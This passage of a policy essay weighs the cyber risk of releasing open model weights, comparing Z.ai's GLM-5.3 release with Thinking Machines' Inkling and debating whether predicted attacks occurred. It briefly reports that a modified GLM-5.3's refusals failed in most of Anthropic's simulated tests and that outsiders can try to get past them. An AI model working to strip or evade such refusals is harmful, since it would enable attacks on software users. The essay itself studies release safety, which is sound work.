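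Published weights let defenders scan their code for flaws even if no company has chosen them as partners or they can't send the code to anyone else's servers. A small supplier of hospital software might well be in both situations. Z.ai's totals don't measure how many such defenders there are or how many flaws they have fixed.

Finding possible flaws may also take less work than confirming them. An earlier article, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), points out that CyberGym doesn't measure the discovery of new vulnerabilities, and that the benchmark's own paper reports 759 raw crashes, which people sorted through to confirm 9 new flaws, or about 84 crashes for each flaw. A large company can pay someone to do the sorting. A volunteer who maintains a free software library in the evenings may just get more reports to sort through, while an attacker who does the same sorting needs only one flaw that works.

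### Whether the predicted attacks happened

On October 6, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people so afraid of Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He wrote that if someone had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. He thought the people warning about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong.

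Lambert's argument has force. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. If a comparable model becomes downloadable and no disaster follows, people who predicted one ought to revise their estimates. Blanco also reports Lambert's point that, according to public information, most of the AI-assisted attacks on record involved closed models. Lambert conceded that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that it would take years to find out the true answer.

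A rush of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which some people called Black October. The worst flaw was in PHP, which runs a large share of websites. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that attackers could use it to take over any computer running a website on an unpatched version, and that several teams had found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. News of the fix got out more than six hours before the agreed time. By October 29, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, thought that researchers and well-meaning hackers were behind most of the important break-ins so far, so there had been no major damage. He expected that to change eventually.

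Almost at once, hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea. That attribution neither implicates GLM-5.3 nor rules it out.

On October 30, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also stressed that an attack needs several things to go right. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, a criminal would still have had to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

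The absence of known attacks involving GLM-5.3 in its first six weeks is good evidence that it did not contribute to a large number of serious attacks, but almost no evidence that it did not contribute to a few. Suppose investigators publicly link an attack to a particular model in 5% of cases, which may be too high an estimate because a stolen file seldom shows what software helped the thief. If GLM-5.3 had contributed to 10 serious attacks in those six weeks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). With 100 attacks, it would be below 1%. The absence of reports also rules out any attack too large to miss, such as one that shut down hospitals across a whole country.

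They are weak evidence about the next year, because criminal groups take time to adopt new tools and people will keep finding better ways to modify the same weights.

Lambert's claim about April has a separate weakness. Defenders had more than four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3, and selected defenders used that time to find flaws in critical software. If little happened in the autumn that followed, it may be because the head start worked, which would support staged release rather than the view that it was unnecessary.

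Both sides made predictions that are hard to prove wrong. Anthropic had written in April that the consequences "could be severe", which no number of months without serious harm can refute, and the other side's "more or less fine" allows for a lot of damage. Predictions with numbers and dates would have been more useful, such as an estimate of how many hospitals would lose their systems to ransomware by August 2027, with and without the release.

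### The two decisions side by side

| | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Components opened | Weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small | Weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and a model card with the test methods; scanning offered as a service |
| Baseline | Existing open-weight models | Mainly leading closed models in the launch figures; outsiders also compared it with earlier open-weight models |
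| Worst-case test | A fine-tuning study by the developer, alongside outside testing for dangerous skills | Evaluation with vetted partners before release; Anthropic's test of a modified copy afterwards |
| Surviving safeguards | The conclusion doesn't depend on refusals surviving | Refusals, which failed in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests |
| Benefits estimated | Described in general terms: wider participation, models that people can inspect and revise | 2,436 flaws found by the developer and its partners; no figure for what public weights add |
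| Conditions for release | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models | About two weeks to finish assessments and strengthen safeguards; 11 days in practice |
| Evidence published | The questions, tests, testers and conclusion | Benchmark scores, methods and scanning totals; later, reports by CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's institute |

Thinking Machines had a better process than Z.ai, though its decision was easier. Its test would have flagged GLM-5.3, since CAISI found, in effect, that the model added something beyond existing open-weight models. Z.ai would then have had to argue that defenders were ready, or that they would gain more than attackers. It may have been right, but 11 days and a list of flaws aren't enough to show that. The framework Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, which calls for much of this reasoning, came out in November, after the release.

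The two decisions are also connected, because the release of GLM-5.3 made it part of the baseline against which other developers compare their models. By early December, Thinking Machines had released a successor to Inkling, Inkling 2 Small, which *Podcast #21* lists among recent models (Lambert, 2026). A developer that now asks whether its model is better at hacking than existing open-weight models faces a much easier test than Inkling did in July, although the hospitals that attackers might target have hardly changed.

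### What an outsider can check

Published weights make some claims unusually easy to check. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat a public benchmark on GLM-5.3, try to get past its refusals, or fine-tune Inkling and a rival model with equal effort and compare them. If Thinking Machines was wrong about Inkling, outsiders can prove it, but only after the release. They can also confirm when the GLM-5.3 weights appeared.

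Outsiders can partly check Z.ai's figure of 2,436 vulnerabilities. As suppliers fix the flaws and publish the details, people can count them and judge how serious they were. Until then, the only evidence for the total is what Z.ai and its partners report. The severity is also unclear, since "medium to high" is a weaker claim than "critical or high", which Z.ai has used for more than 1,000 flaws.

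Most researchers can check only half of Anthropic's comparison. They can rerun ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 but can't get access to Mythos Preview, and no outsider can rerun a private benchmark. However, two organisations with no reason to help Anthropic's argument produced figures that fit it. CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench in July, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3.

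Outsiders must take the decisions themselves mostly on trust. There is no agreed threshold for "material risk", so a reader who reproduced every Inkling score could still disagree with the conclusion. Outsiders also cannot tell what Z.ai learned from its partners during those 11 days, or whether any finding would have made it wait. The partners could help by publishing what they told Z.ai before August 25, leaving out the details of unfixed flaws.
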